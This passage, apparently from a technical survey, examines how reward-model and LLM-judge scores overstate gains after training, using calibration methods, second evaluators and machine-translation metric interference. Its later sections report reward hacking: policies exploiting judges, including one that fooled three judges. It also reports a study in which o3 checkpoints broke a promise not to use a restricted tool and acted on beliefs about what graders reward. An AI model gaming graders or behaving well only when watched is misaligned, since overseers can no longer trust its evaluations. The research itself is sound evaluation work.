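James Fiedler tested this correction on real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used the answer key to determine whether each answer was actually correct. He estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied them to both models, as a developer might when only the older model's answers have been labeled.

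| Subject | True difference (Gemma − Qwen) | Raw judge | Shared Rogan–Gladen correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge favoured Qwen, passing 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. The correction made the mistake two and a half times as large, and its 95% interval of −0.493 to −0.194 made the result look conclusive. In law, the raw judge overrated both models by about 0.39, and these errors happened to cancel. The correction replaced a nearly exact estimate with one that was 0.10 too high, though with a wide interval.

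Fiedler also measured the judge's error rates on Gemma's answers. These gave a clear warning in biology, where J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, but a developer with labels for Qwen alone would have missed it. The mathematics result is more worrying because the corrected interval excluded the true difference even though the difference in J was not statistically significant. Neither model had been trained against the judge, so optimisation did not cause these failures. Error rates may differ less between two checkpoints of one model, but training against the judge could make them diverge.

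Using the reference labels in a different formula does not solve this. On a pass/fail test, a natural family of corrections starts from the reference model's labelled pass rate θ₀ and adds a multiple of the change in the judged pass rate:

estimated θ₁ = θ₀ + λ × (p₁ − p₀).

Setting λ = 1 leaves the difference uncorrected. Fiedler shows that if the error rates are the same in both arms, the estimate is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Regression calibration sets λ to the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of failed answers that are correct, which is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 in the invented example. The true gain in that example is zero, but these three values of λ give estimated gains of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.06, respectively. None of them can remove a false gain or reverse a wrong sign, because λ comes from the reference arm and is positive for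 any judge better than chance.

### Regression calibration after pure selection

Regression calibration replaces each score with the quality that the reference labels predict for it. The developer estimates m(r) = E[V | R = r, A = 0], applies it to every score in both arms, and compares the averages:

estimated effect = E[m(R) | A = 1] − E[m(R) | A = 0].

Statisticians developed the method for noisy explanatory variables, where it usually enlarges an estimated effect, but here it shrinks the effect. In the normal example, m(r) = 0.5r, so the method converts a score gain of 2.0 into an estimated quality gain of 1.0, the correct value.

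The correction succeeds because pure selection preserves surrogacy. Fix a prompt, and suppose that training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that depends only on its score:

π(y) = π₀(y) × w(R(y)).

Reweighting under a KL penalty has this form, with w(r) = exp(sr)/Z. So does best-of-n, where w(r) = n F(r)^(n−1) for continuous scores and F(r) is the share of reference responses that score below r. Among the trained model's responses with score r, the share that have quality v is

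[sum of π₀(y) w(r) over responses with score r and quality v] / [sum of π₀(y) w(r) over all responses with score r].

Every term contains the same factor w(r), which cancels, leaving the share of the reference model's responses with score r that have quality v. Selection changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of good and bad responses at each score.

The proof does not require normal distributions. In the example with four equally likely responses, those scoring 4, 6 and 8 had average qualities of 5, 6 and 7. After best-of-2 selection, these scores occur with probabilities 1/16, 8/16 and 7/16. The predicted average quality is therefore (1×5 + 8×6 + 7×7)/16 = 6.375, which exactly equals the true average.

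The weight includes Z(x), which varies by prompt, so surrogacy holds within each prompt but not necessarily in a pool of many prompts. In Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data, an estimate based on the pooled relationship would have put the improvement from selection at about twice its real size.

The developer also has to calibrate the same score that guided selection. Suppose a judge's grades vary between runs and training selects for a response's average grade over many runs. In the normal example, let R be that average, and let a single grade add independent noise of variance 1. Expected quality in the reference data then rises by only a third of a point per point of a single grade. The trained model's grades still rise by 2.0, so the calibrated gain is 0.67 instead of 1.0. Averaging enough grades per output to recover R removes this bias, although it cannot correct the raw comparison.

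### Added error and missing overlap

Real training can spread a habit to every response as well as select among responses. Suppose training selects at s = 1 and also teaches the policy to open every response with a flattering sentence, which adds 1.0 to each score without improving quality. The score gain is now 3.0, which regression calibration halves to 1.5, but the true gain is still 1.0. Regression calibration attributes half of every extra point to quality because that was the correct share for the reference model's responses.

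The calibrated gain can also be too low. If training adds 1.0 of real quality to every response instead of flattery, the score gain is again 3.0 and the calibrated gain is again 1.5, but the true gain is 2.0.

Even when surrogacy holds exactly, the labelled reference outputs may not include scores as high as the trained model's. At s = 3, the trained model's mean score in the normal example is 6, and only about 1 in 90,000 reference outputs scores that high. Among 1,000 labelled reference outputs, the highest score would typically be about 4.6. About 84% of the trained model's outputs would score higher, so their calibrated values would depend on extending a fitted line beyond the data. Ackerman and colleagues require overlap for their own correction. In their example, a validation study whose oldest participant is fifty cannot supply a correction for older trial participants.

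In the normal example the line happens to continue straight, but in the earlier example with a rare exploit it doesn't. There the reward model scored ordinary responses perfectly, but one response in 1,000 had a quality of −2 and a score of 6. If the developer labels 500 reference outputs, there is a 61% chance that none is the exploit. In that case the reward model looks perfect on the labeled outputs, so calibration leaves every score unchanged. At s = 1.25 the developer would then report a gain of 3.4 although quality had fallen by 0.2. Training was pure selection, so surrogacy held throughout, but the developer had no data to estimate m(6).

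A calibration should therefore be tested on each new model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrate judge scores against a small set of gold labels, then use labels from each policy to check whether the calibration is unbiased for that policy. Labels from the reference policy alone could not provide this check. In a test on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five policies, one deliberately adversarial, the adversarial policy failed the check, and the method therefore gave no estimate of its absolute quality.

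### Why the true effect is not identified

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. The argument that the true effect is not identified here has three premises.

1. The data consist of the joint distribution of quality and score in the reference arm, and the distribution of score in the trained arm.
2. The trained model's average quality is the average of E[V | R = r, A = 1] over its scores, and the data include no measurement of this conditional average.
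3. Training can produce the same distribution of scores with different values of E[V | R = r, A = 1].

Some pairs of training runs therefore have identical data but different true effects. Any formula applied to the data gives the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong for at least one.

The normal example supports the third premise. All three runs in the table start from the same reference model and end up with normally distributed scores with mean 3 and variance 2.

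| What training did | Score gain | True gain | Regression calibration | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection at s = 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Selection at s = 1, plus 1.0 of error in every response | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Selection at s = 1, plus 1.0 of quality in every response | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The true gain could also lie outside the range 1.0 to 2.0, because a run that lowered average quality by 1 and raised average error by 4 would give the same scores. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) states the general principle that, without any assumption about how a measurement depends on the truth, the measurement gives no information about the truth's distribution. On a pass/fail test, a judged pass rate of 0.70 is compatible with any true pass rate from 0 to 1. The answers could all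 be incorrect or all be correct, with the judge passing 70% of them in either case.

The reward model did not change, so its error on any particular text is the same before and after training. However, the reference labels reveal that error only on texts that the reference model writes. A developer could train a second model to predict the error from the text, but the prediction would amount to a new evaluation of quality, and its accuracy on the trained model's outputs would be unknown without further labels.

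A more practical objection is that the developer can observe other features of the outputs, such as length, format and topic, and weight the labelled reference outputs to match the trained model's outputs on them. This removes any error that the features explain. Ackerman and colleagues tried a similar method on diet reports. They weighted an outside validation study of 484 people to resemble the PREMIER participants in age, sex, race, education and body mass, and used it to estimate the control group's average reporting error. Weighting reduced the bias of that estimate from 0.077 to 0.016 for reports at 18 months, but increased it from 0.001 to 0.099 for reports at six months. Even when weighting works, it misses any effect of treatment on reporting that the measured features do not explain. For a reward model, that would include any exploit the developer has not thought to measure.

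The objection with the most force concerns the first premise. Developers of language models often know the probability that each policy gives to a response, information that has no counterpart in a diet trial. They can use it to weight the labelled reference outputs directly:

E[V | A = 1] = E[V × π(y)/π₀(y) | A = 0].

This is importance weighting. It assumes only that the reference model could have produced every response the trained model produces, so it doesn't need surrogacy or non-differential error. The true effect is identified in principle, but estimating it can take too many labels. At s = 1 in the normal example, 1,000 labelled outputs from the reference model give about as much precision as 135 direct labels on the trained model's outputs. At s = 3, the variance of the weights is so large that even a million labelled outputs would give less precision than one direct label.

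The effective sample size, a standard warning sign, can also fail to reveal the problem. In the exploit example at s = 1.25, suppose again that none of the 500 labelled outputs is the exploit. If the developer rescales the weights to sum to one, as is common, the effective sample size is about 105, which seems adequate. But the estimated gain is 1.25, because the calculation omits the exploit, which makes up 45% of the trained model's outputs. Landesberg and Narayan found that importance-weighted estimates failed on the Chatbot Arena data even when the effective sample size exceeded 90% of the actual sample size, and they attribute this to poor coverage.

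A developer can also use the probabilities to test whether training was pure selection. Of all policies with a given average score, the one that selection produces diverges least from the reference model. In the table that minimum is 2.25 nats, so a divergence of 2.5 nats means that training did something besides selection. This test cannot distinguish added error from added quality, because the run with added error and the run with added quality have the same divergence. The developer can also check whether the trained model's scores look like the reference scores reweighted by exp(sr) and reject pure selection if they do not, but all three runs would pass that check.

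### How much differential error would explain the gain

If the data do not determine an effect, an analyst can add an assumption that makes the effect determinable and then vary that assumption, or make weaker assumptions and report a range. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls the first approach sensitivity analysis and the second bounds.

For continuous scores, VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, give the formula

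true effect = (measured effect − direct effect) / slope.

The direct effect is how much training changes the score of an output of given quality. The formula assumes that the slope of score on quality is the same in both arms. The developer tries a range of direct effects and sees how the conclusion changes. With a slope of 1 and the measured gain of 1.2 from the first section, a direct effect of 0.4 would leave a true gain of 0.8, 0.7 would leave 0.5, and 1.2 would leave none.

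For pass/fail outcomes, VanderWeele and Li work with ratios. If training truly raised the pass rate or left it alone, then

true ratio of pass rates ≥ measured ratio / k,

where k is the larger of two ratios between the trained arm and the reference arm: that of the judge's sensitivities, and that of the rates at which it passes incorrect answers. It follows that a measured ratio can be entirely false only if k is at least as large.

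In the earlier example, the judged pass rate rose from 0.60 to 0.70, a ratio of 1.17. Sensitivity cannot have risen by that factor, because it started at 0.90 and would exceed 1. If the gain is false, the rate of passing incorrect answers must therefore have risen from 0.30 to at least 0.35. This threshold is cautious, because producing the whole gain can require a larger rise. With a true pass rate of 0.50 and unchanged sensitivity, the rate would have to reach 0.50. But the ratio rule doesn't require knowing the true pass rate.

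Differential error can explain away an effect more easily than confounding can. VanderWeele and Li calculate that an unmeasured confounder could fully account for a ratio of 1.1 only if it had a ratio of at least 1.43 with both the treatment and the outcome, whereas differential error would need a ratio of only 1.1. They also recommend reporting how much error would move the confidence interval to include no effect. In a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, low social support in pregnancy was associated with 1.51 times the odds of depression (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.22). Under some conditions on the misclassification, differential error would need an odds ratio of 1.51 to explain the estimate, but only 1.03 to make the interval include no effect.

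A sensitivity analysis is more informative when the developer can defend a narrower range of direct effects, but past experiments on training against a reward model support a very wide range. The gap between reward and accuracy stayed flat in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, while in the runs by Gao and colleagues the error eventually grew faster than the score. A developer could borrow a value from an earlier run that had gold labels, but it might not apply to the new run. Even within a single trial, PREMIER, the difference in reporting error between the arms fell from 0.11 at six months to 0.03 at 18 months.

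### When a measured gain is at least an upper limit

Evaluators can bound the true gain with a weaker assumption than a guess about the size of the error, for example an assumption about its direction. If training did not lower the reward model's average error, the differential bias is zero or positive, and the true gain is at most the measured gain.

Under pure selection, labels on reference outputs can support this claim. Let g(r) be the average error of reference outputs that score r, and suppose that g never decreases as r rises. Selection uses a weight w(r) that also never decreases and averages 1 over the reference outputs. The change in average error is then

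E[e | A = 1] − E[e | A = 0] = Cov₀(w(R), g(R)).

This covariance cannot be negative. For two independently drawn reference scores r and r′, the product (w(r) − w(r′)) × (g(r) − g(r′)) is never negative, because both differences have the same sign or one of them is zero. The average of this product is twice the covariance. In calibration terms, the condition is that predicted quality rises by at most one point per point of score. In the normal example it rises by half a point, so the measured gain of 2.0 is a valid upper limit on the true gain of 1.0.

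The condition depends on the scale of the scores, because a reward model that compresses quality differences can understate a gain. A real improvement that does not come from selection can also violate the limit, as in the earlier example where a judge with constant error rates measured a true gain of 0.10 as 0.06.

If the trained model's outputs are no better on average than reference outputs with the same score, the gain after regression calibration is an upper limit on the true gain, and it can be tighter than the uncorrected gain. This condition holds for the run that added flattery, where the calibrated gain was 1.5 and the true gain was 1.0. It fails for the run that added real quality, where the true gain was 2.0. The uncorrected gain of 3.0 is an upper limit for both runs.

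A developer can use an upper limit on the improvement to reject a training change but not to approve one. If the change must improve quality by 2 points to be worthwhile and the training reward has risen by only 1, the developer can drop it without collecting gold labels, assuming the training reward doesn't understate the improvement. A rise of 5 points would leave the decision open, because the true improvement could still be less than 2.

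A lower limit on the true effect requires another assumption. Huang and Makar (2022), in *Conditional differential measurement error*, consider a trial in which only one group's outcomes have differential error, such as older women who exaggerate how well they followed a diet. They assume that the error inflates the measured effect in that group and that the true effect there is at least as large as in the accurately measured group. The mismeasured group's true effect is then at least the other group's effect and at most its own measured effect. They prove that these assumptions can't narrow the range further.

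In a test on a dataset of 4,802 people with simulated errors, the method's ranges were about 9 units wide on average, compared with 66 for a method that used only the highest and lowest observed outcomes. The wider ranges always contained the true effect, while the narrower ones sometimes missed it, usually by a small amount and more often when little of the apparent effect was error.

For a language model, the accurately measured group could be prompts with an answer key. Suppose training raises accuracy on mathematics problems by 4 points and a reward model's scores for essays by 12 points on the same scale. If the reward model's error on essays did not fall, and essays truly improved at least as much as mathematics, the true gain on essays is between 4 and 12 points. The second assumption is hard to defend after training against the reward model, because the policy might learn to write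 worse essays that score well while its mathematics improves. The true gain on essays would then be below 4 points.

Assumed limits on the judge's error rates can also bound the true pass rate, but the limits have to hold for the trained model's outputs. In the example with more convincing wrong answers, a developer might use reference labels to put sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.65 and 0.75. The judged pass rate of 0.70 would then imply a true rate between 0.58 and 0.75. The true rate was 0.50, outside this range, because specificity had fallen to 0.50. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, constrain a judge's error rates similarly, but derive the limits from human labels on the outputs of the model under evaluation. They show that misplaced limits bias the estimate.

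Finkelstein and colleagues use linear programming to compute the narrowest possible bounds under many combinations of assumptions. In one example, a randomised trial with an outcome on a scale from 0 to 5, they assume that treatment affects the measurement only by changing the true outcome, but allow unmeasured factors to influence both the outcome and its measurement. These assumptions alone don't narrow the range of possible effects. The range excludes zero once they also assume that treatment never worsens anyone's true outcome and that a better true outcome never lowers the measurement. For a training change, the first added assumption would be that training made no output worse, which is part of what the evaluation is supposed to find out.

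## Evaluating with a second reward model

When developers cannot tell from the training reward model's scores how much a policy improved, they can score both arms with a second reward model that was not used in training. This takes little extra work and is common. It works less well the more errors the two reward models share.

### Shared error and own error

Let R₁ be the training reward model's score for an output and R₂ the second evaluator's score for the same output:

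R₁ = V + c + u₁
R₂ = V + c + u₂.

The shared error c is common to both reward models, and the own errors u₁ and u₂ are each specific to one. In the normal example of the previous sections, quality and error each have variance 1 among the reference model's responses. We now split the error variance into 0.3 for shared error and 0.7 for own error, give R₂ the same variances, and assume that quality, c, u₁ and u₂ are independent.

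Optimising against R₁ at strength s = 1 raises the average of each component by its covariance with R₁.

| Component | Rise in average | Part of R₁'s gain | Part of R₂'s gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality V | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared error c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Training model's own error u₁ | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |
| Second evaluator's own error u₂ | 0 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2.0** | **1.3** |

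The training reward rises by 2.0, the second evaluator's score by 1.3, and true quality by 1.0. The two evaluators are equally accurate on the reference model's outputs, where each has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The second evaluator's gain is closer to the true gain only because training never selected for u₂.

In this example, the second evaluator overstates the gain by s times the covariance between the two models' errors, so an inaccurate evaluator can still give a nearly unbiased estimate. An evaluator with an error variance of 3, of which 0.1 is shared, would measure a gain of 1.1. Its scores have a variance of 4 instead of 2, so the developer would need twice as many outputs for the same precision.

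### What agreement can show

For any two evaluators on the same scale, and whatever training did, subtracting one measured effect from the other gives

**gain in R₁ − gain in R₂ = differential bias of R₁ − differential bias of R₂.**

Subtracting the second model's estimate from the training model's cancels the true effect. In the example, the difference is 2.0 − 1.3 = 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is the part of the training model's error that the second model does not share. Two evaluators with the same differential bias will therefore give the same estimate, however large that bias is.

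The scores alone cannot distinguish shared error from quality. If quality had a variance of 1.3 and the evaluators shared no error, every score in both arms would have the same distribution as before. The two gains would again be 2.0 and 1.3, but the true gain would be 1.3. Gold labels on the reference model's outputs would distinguish these two cases. They would not help if training had also taught the policy a habit that raises both scores equally, because two evaluators, like one, cannot show whether such a habit adds error or quality.

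Disagreement between the two evaluators is more useful than agreement. If the second evaluator's average error (its score minus true quality) did not fall during training, its measured gain is an upper limit on the true gain, and the training reward overstates the true gain by at least the difference between the two measured gains. This condition can fail, because a second evaluator can also be biased against the trained model.

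### Metric interference in translation

Machine translation has the longest record of this problem, because its researchers have many automatic metrics and regularly use them both to choose outputs and to grade them. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls using the same or a related metric for both purposes "metric interference".

They studied a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system generates a pool of candidate translations, 20 in this case, and a metric scores each one using the other candidates in place of a human reference. The system then outputs the candidate with the best average score. The researchers applied this to a 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, and compared the results with its ordinary output. COMET, BLEURT, CometKiwi and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF and BLEU count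 the characters or words that a translation shares with a reference. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Output chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

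Choosing outputs by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48. Earlier research had linked COMET gains of more than 1 point to people preferring the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high when COMET also chose the output. A developer checking the result with CometKiwi or MetricX would have seen an improvement, while one using BLEURT would have seen a slight decline. On the other three language pairs, all the neural metrics agreed on the direction of change.

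To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers compared it with switching from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one, an upgrade that involved no metric. After the switch, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. After selection by COMET, they did so for about 63%, and for roughly a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Even translations whose chrF did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selection by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, though less strongly. COMET and BLEURT scores correlate at 0.75 across individual translations, probably because their developers used similar data and architectures.

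Word overlap is a crude standard, so these shifts could have been real improvements that chrF missed. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with human scores from the 2024 competition at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. They found the same differential error, with COMET scores too high relative to the human ratings when COMET had been used to choose the output. In the same competition, a Tower-v2 system that used COMET to choose its output ranked first on all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges.

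Language-model judges behaved similarly. When a judge called Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese-to-English translations, its average grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06 and the grade from a second judge, InstructScore, improved slightly, but scores on the translation metrics COMET and chrF fell. If these metrics were right, the agreement between the two judges would have been misleading.

Interference was milder when metrics selected training data instead of outputs. The researchers trained four copies of a small model, one on a random sample of translations and each of the others on translations that a different metric had rated highly. Most metrics scored these three models above the one trained on the random sample, and the model trained on CometKiwi's selection improved even on word-overlap metrics. But CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each scored the model trained on its own selection highest, so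 their scores could not show which of the three was best.

### Correcting one metric with others

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that needs no human labels. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations by a system that no metric influenced. It then replaces the affected system's COMET score with the one predicted from those other metrics.

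The prediction leaves out whatever is specific to COMET but keeps the errors that COMET shares with the other metrics, as the researchers acknowledge. In the normal example, predicting the training score from the average of many other evaluators would reduce the gain from 2.0 to 1.3. With only one other evaluator, noise flattens the prediction and reduces the gain to 0.85, which is below the true gain.

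The measured benefit of MintAdjust was small. The researchers scored each method on how closely it agreed with human judges about which of two systems was better and how clearly, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Over all pairs that included the affected system, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and unadjusted COMET scored 0.8277. Over pairs of high-quality systems, the scores were 0.6846 and 0.6775. The best of 18 variants scored 0.866, but picking the highest of many scores tends to overstate performance.

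More surprisingly, COMET ranked the systems about as well as CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, and much better than chrF, even though it had been used to choose the output. Replacing COMET with any one of them would not have helped, because their scores were less inflated but had other errors.

### When the second evaluator is wrong

When chrF falls while COMET rises, trusting chrF is not always correct, though a cautious developer might do so because chrF had no part in the selection. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, found one case where trusting chrF would have been a mistake and another where it would have been correct.

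Qwen2.5 models generated up to 1,024 translations of each text, and CometKiwi selected the one it rated highest. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages per model on a scale from 0 to 100. Selection raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 45 to 67 and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 69 to 75. The annotators often rated small models with selection above larger ones without it, whereas BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) never put a smaller model ahead. Good translations can use different words from the reference, so a word-overlap metric can understate a real gain.

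For English to Icelandic, which the models handled badly, BLEU and chrF++ dropped for all but the largest model, while the neural metrics all rose steadily. The selected translations often mixed in text from unrelated languages such as Chinese, so the word-overlap metrics were right here. The neural metrics shared an error, so adding more of them would have given more false reassurance. The metrics disagreed in much the same way in both languages, so people who could read the translations had to check which metrics were right.

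### The WMT competitions of 2025 and 2026

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), organisers of that year's competition, warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that had used quality metrics to choose among candidate translations. They said human evaluation would replace this ranking.

For most languages, the ranking combined two scores from language-model judges and three from trained metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first on all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using a larger version of one of those metrics and a similarly prompted language-model judge as rewards. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall, placing in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs.

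The widest gap was for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77 for GPT-4.1. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and metrics can easily miss this error when the expected dialect isn't specified. Training against metrics had exaggerated the model's ranking, but it was still a good translation system. Human annotators gave it 88.2 for English to Chinese, just behind the winner's 88.4, and it was the best small open model on 10 language pairs.

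The rules for the following year's competition (WMT, 2026) drop the preliminary automatic ranking. Under these rules, people evaluate every team's main system, except obviously broken ones and possibly the weakest if there are too many.

### A policy that deceived three judges

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how a second evaluator can fail even when it is larger than the training judge, comes from another developer and uses a different method. Most policies trained on small judges without reasoning eventually reached their own judge's maximum score of 9 on new prompts, while their scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. These policies mostly exploited errors that the gold judge did not share, so its scores revealed the problem.

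Policies trained on judges that reasoned before scoring also reached almost the maximum score from their own judges, but the gold judge's scores rose too. For the policy the researchers inspected most closely, both judges scored the responses too highly, because the responses did not do what users had asked.

They then tried a third judge, using Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model (here GPT-4.1) compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. Arena-Hard differs from the training setup in its judge, its prompts and its use of comparisons instead of scores. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts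 by similar means. A developer who saw only these results would have concluded that a small model had nearly caught up with o3.

The researchers also found a likely source of the shared error. They trained one set of reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before training on its scores, and another set on the scores alone. The 4-billion-parameter judges from the two sets agreed with the gold judge almost equally, at 0.859 and 0.851. But policies trained on the imitating judges scored highly with the gold judge, while those trained on the other judges scored well only with their own. Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's errors as well as its skill. Another possibility is that the imitating judges were hard to exploit in simpler ways, so training continued until the policy found a method that worked on both them and the gold judge. In either case, a test on ordinary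 responses could not have revealed how much exploitable error the two judges shared.

The transfer had limits, since policies that started from two other models did not do as well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might not have failed. But rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the pattern did not fix its scores, which suggests that developers cannot count on patching an evaluator once they know about an exploit.

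### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that choosing a second judge from a different company offers only modest protection. The study used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to examine questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
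|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since many models will choose a tempting wrong option, or a correct option that the answer key marks as wrong. But a policy under optimisation might also learn to produce tempting mistakes.

On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 5 points when one model was a standard deviation more accurate than average, and rising further when both were accurate. On Hugging Face, where each model's architecture was also known, sharing a company or an architecture added about 7 or 8 points. The link with accuracy also appeared there, and in a separate test in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

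The most accurate judges are the obvious candidates for a second evaluator, but they also tend to share the most error. However, the figures describe mistakes in answering questions, and two models might share fewer or more mistakes when grading essays. The figures are also averages over ordinary questions, while the error that matters for an evaluation is the error the two judges share on the trained policy's outputs.

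Shared mistakes can also hide real progress. A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own will mark a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. If training makes a policy better than both judges, both sets of scores may understate the gain.

### What an ensemble removes

Developers sometimes average the scores of several reward models. In the normal example, if K evaluators have the same shared error and their individual errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.3 + 0.7/K. As K grows, this falls towards 0.3, the variance of the shared error. The table uses an optimisation strength of s = 1 throughout, so the true gain is always 1.0.

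| Optimised against | Evaluated with | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | The same reward model | 2.0 |
| One reward model | Average of that model and four others | 1.44 |
| One reward model | Average of the four others | 1.3 |
| Average of five | The same average | 1.44 |
| Average of five | A sixth reward model | 1.3 |

Adding evaluators that training did not use makes the estimate of 1.3 more precise but brings it no closer to 1.0. Including the training reward model in the average makes the estimate worse, even though the ensemble is larger.

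An ensemble helps more as a training target. Because its scores contain less error, the policy gains more quality for the same divergence from the reference model. At 1 nat, optimising against the average of five reward models raises quality by 1.18, compared with 1.0 for a single model. The developer still needs another way to measure that gain.

Majority voting among pass/fail judges can enlarge a false gain. In the earlier example, where the trained model's incorrect answers were more convincing, the share of incorrect answers that one judge passed rose from 30% to 50%, which produced a false gain of 0.10. If three such judges err independently on each answer but all find the new incorrect answers more convincing, a majority of them passes only 21.6% of the reference model's incorrect answers but still passes 50% of the trained model's. The vote makes the evaluation more accurate only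 for the reference model, so the false gain rises to 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.216) = 0.14.

### Models that aim at the grader

So far, training has not optimised the policy to exploit the second evaluator's own error, because it never used that evaluator. This may change if the policy learns to infer what graders generally reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Graders here include evaluation graders and monitors as well as the reward model used in training. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise from its outputs because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

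To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, written like news articles or academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewards, beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour.

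The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless coding-style preferences instead of honesty, the grader's influence on the model also tended to grow during training, though more clearly in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers, or between either of them and a fictional law, the influence of each side changed much less.

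Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The shift changed far less in a weaker test-cheating version of Kimi K2.5, according to the researchers' summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

These experiments did not test whether a policy can exploit an evaluator it has not encountered. The researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader, and a policy that guessed wrong about a second evaluator would gain nothing. But many judges have similar instructions and reward similar things, such as apparent thoroughness, so a guess could easily be right. A policy that targets graders in general would raise the second evaluator's score by more than the 1.3 in the normal example, and gold labels on the reference model's outputs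 would not predict the extra increase.

Changing the evaluator also does little to address a policy that behaves well because it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment evaluations and still behave badly where oversight is absent or flawed. In that case, the evaluator can be entirely correct about the outputs it scores.

### Choosing a second evaluator

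Most importantly, a second evaluator's average error should not change with training. It helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the training reward model, but that is not sufficient, as chrF shows, because training may change something, such as word choice, that affects only the second evaluator's errors.

Two evaluators are more likely to make different errors if they reach their scores in different ways than if they only come from different developers. Running a program's tests, for instance, gives information that a judge cannot get from reading the code, and the result does not depend on how persuasive the accompanying explanation is. Two language models that read the same text with the same instructions could share many mistakes, and could share even more if one learned from the other's scores or reasoning.

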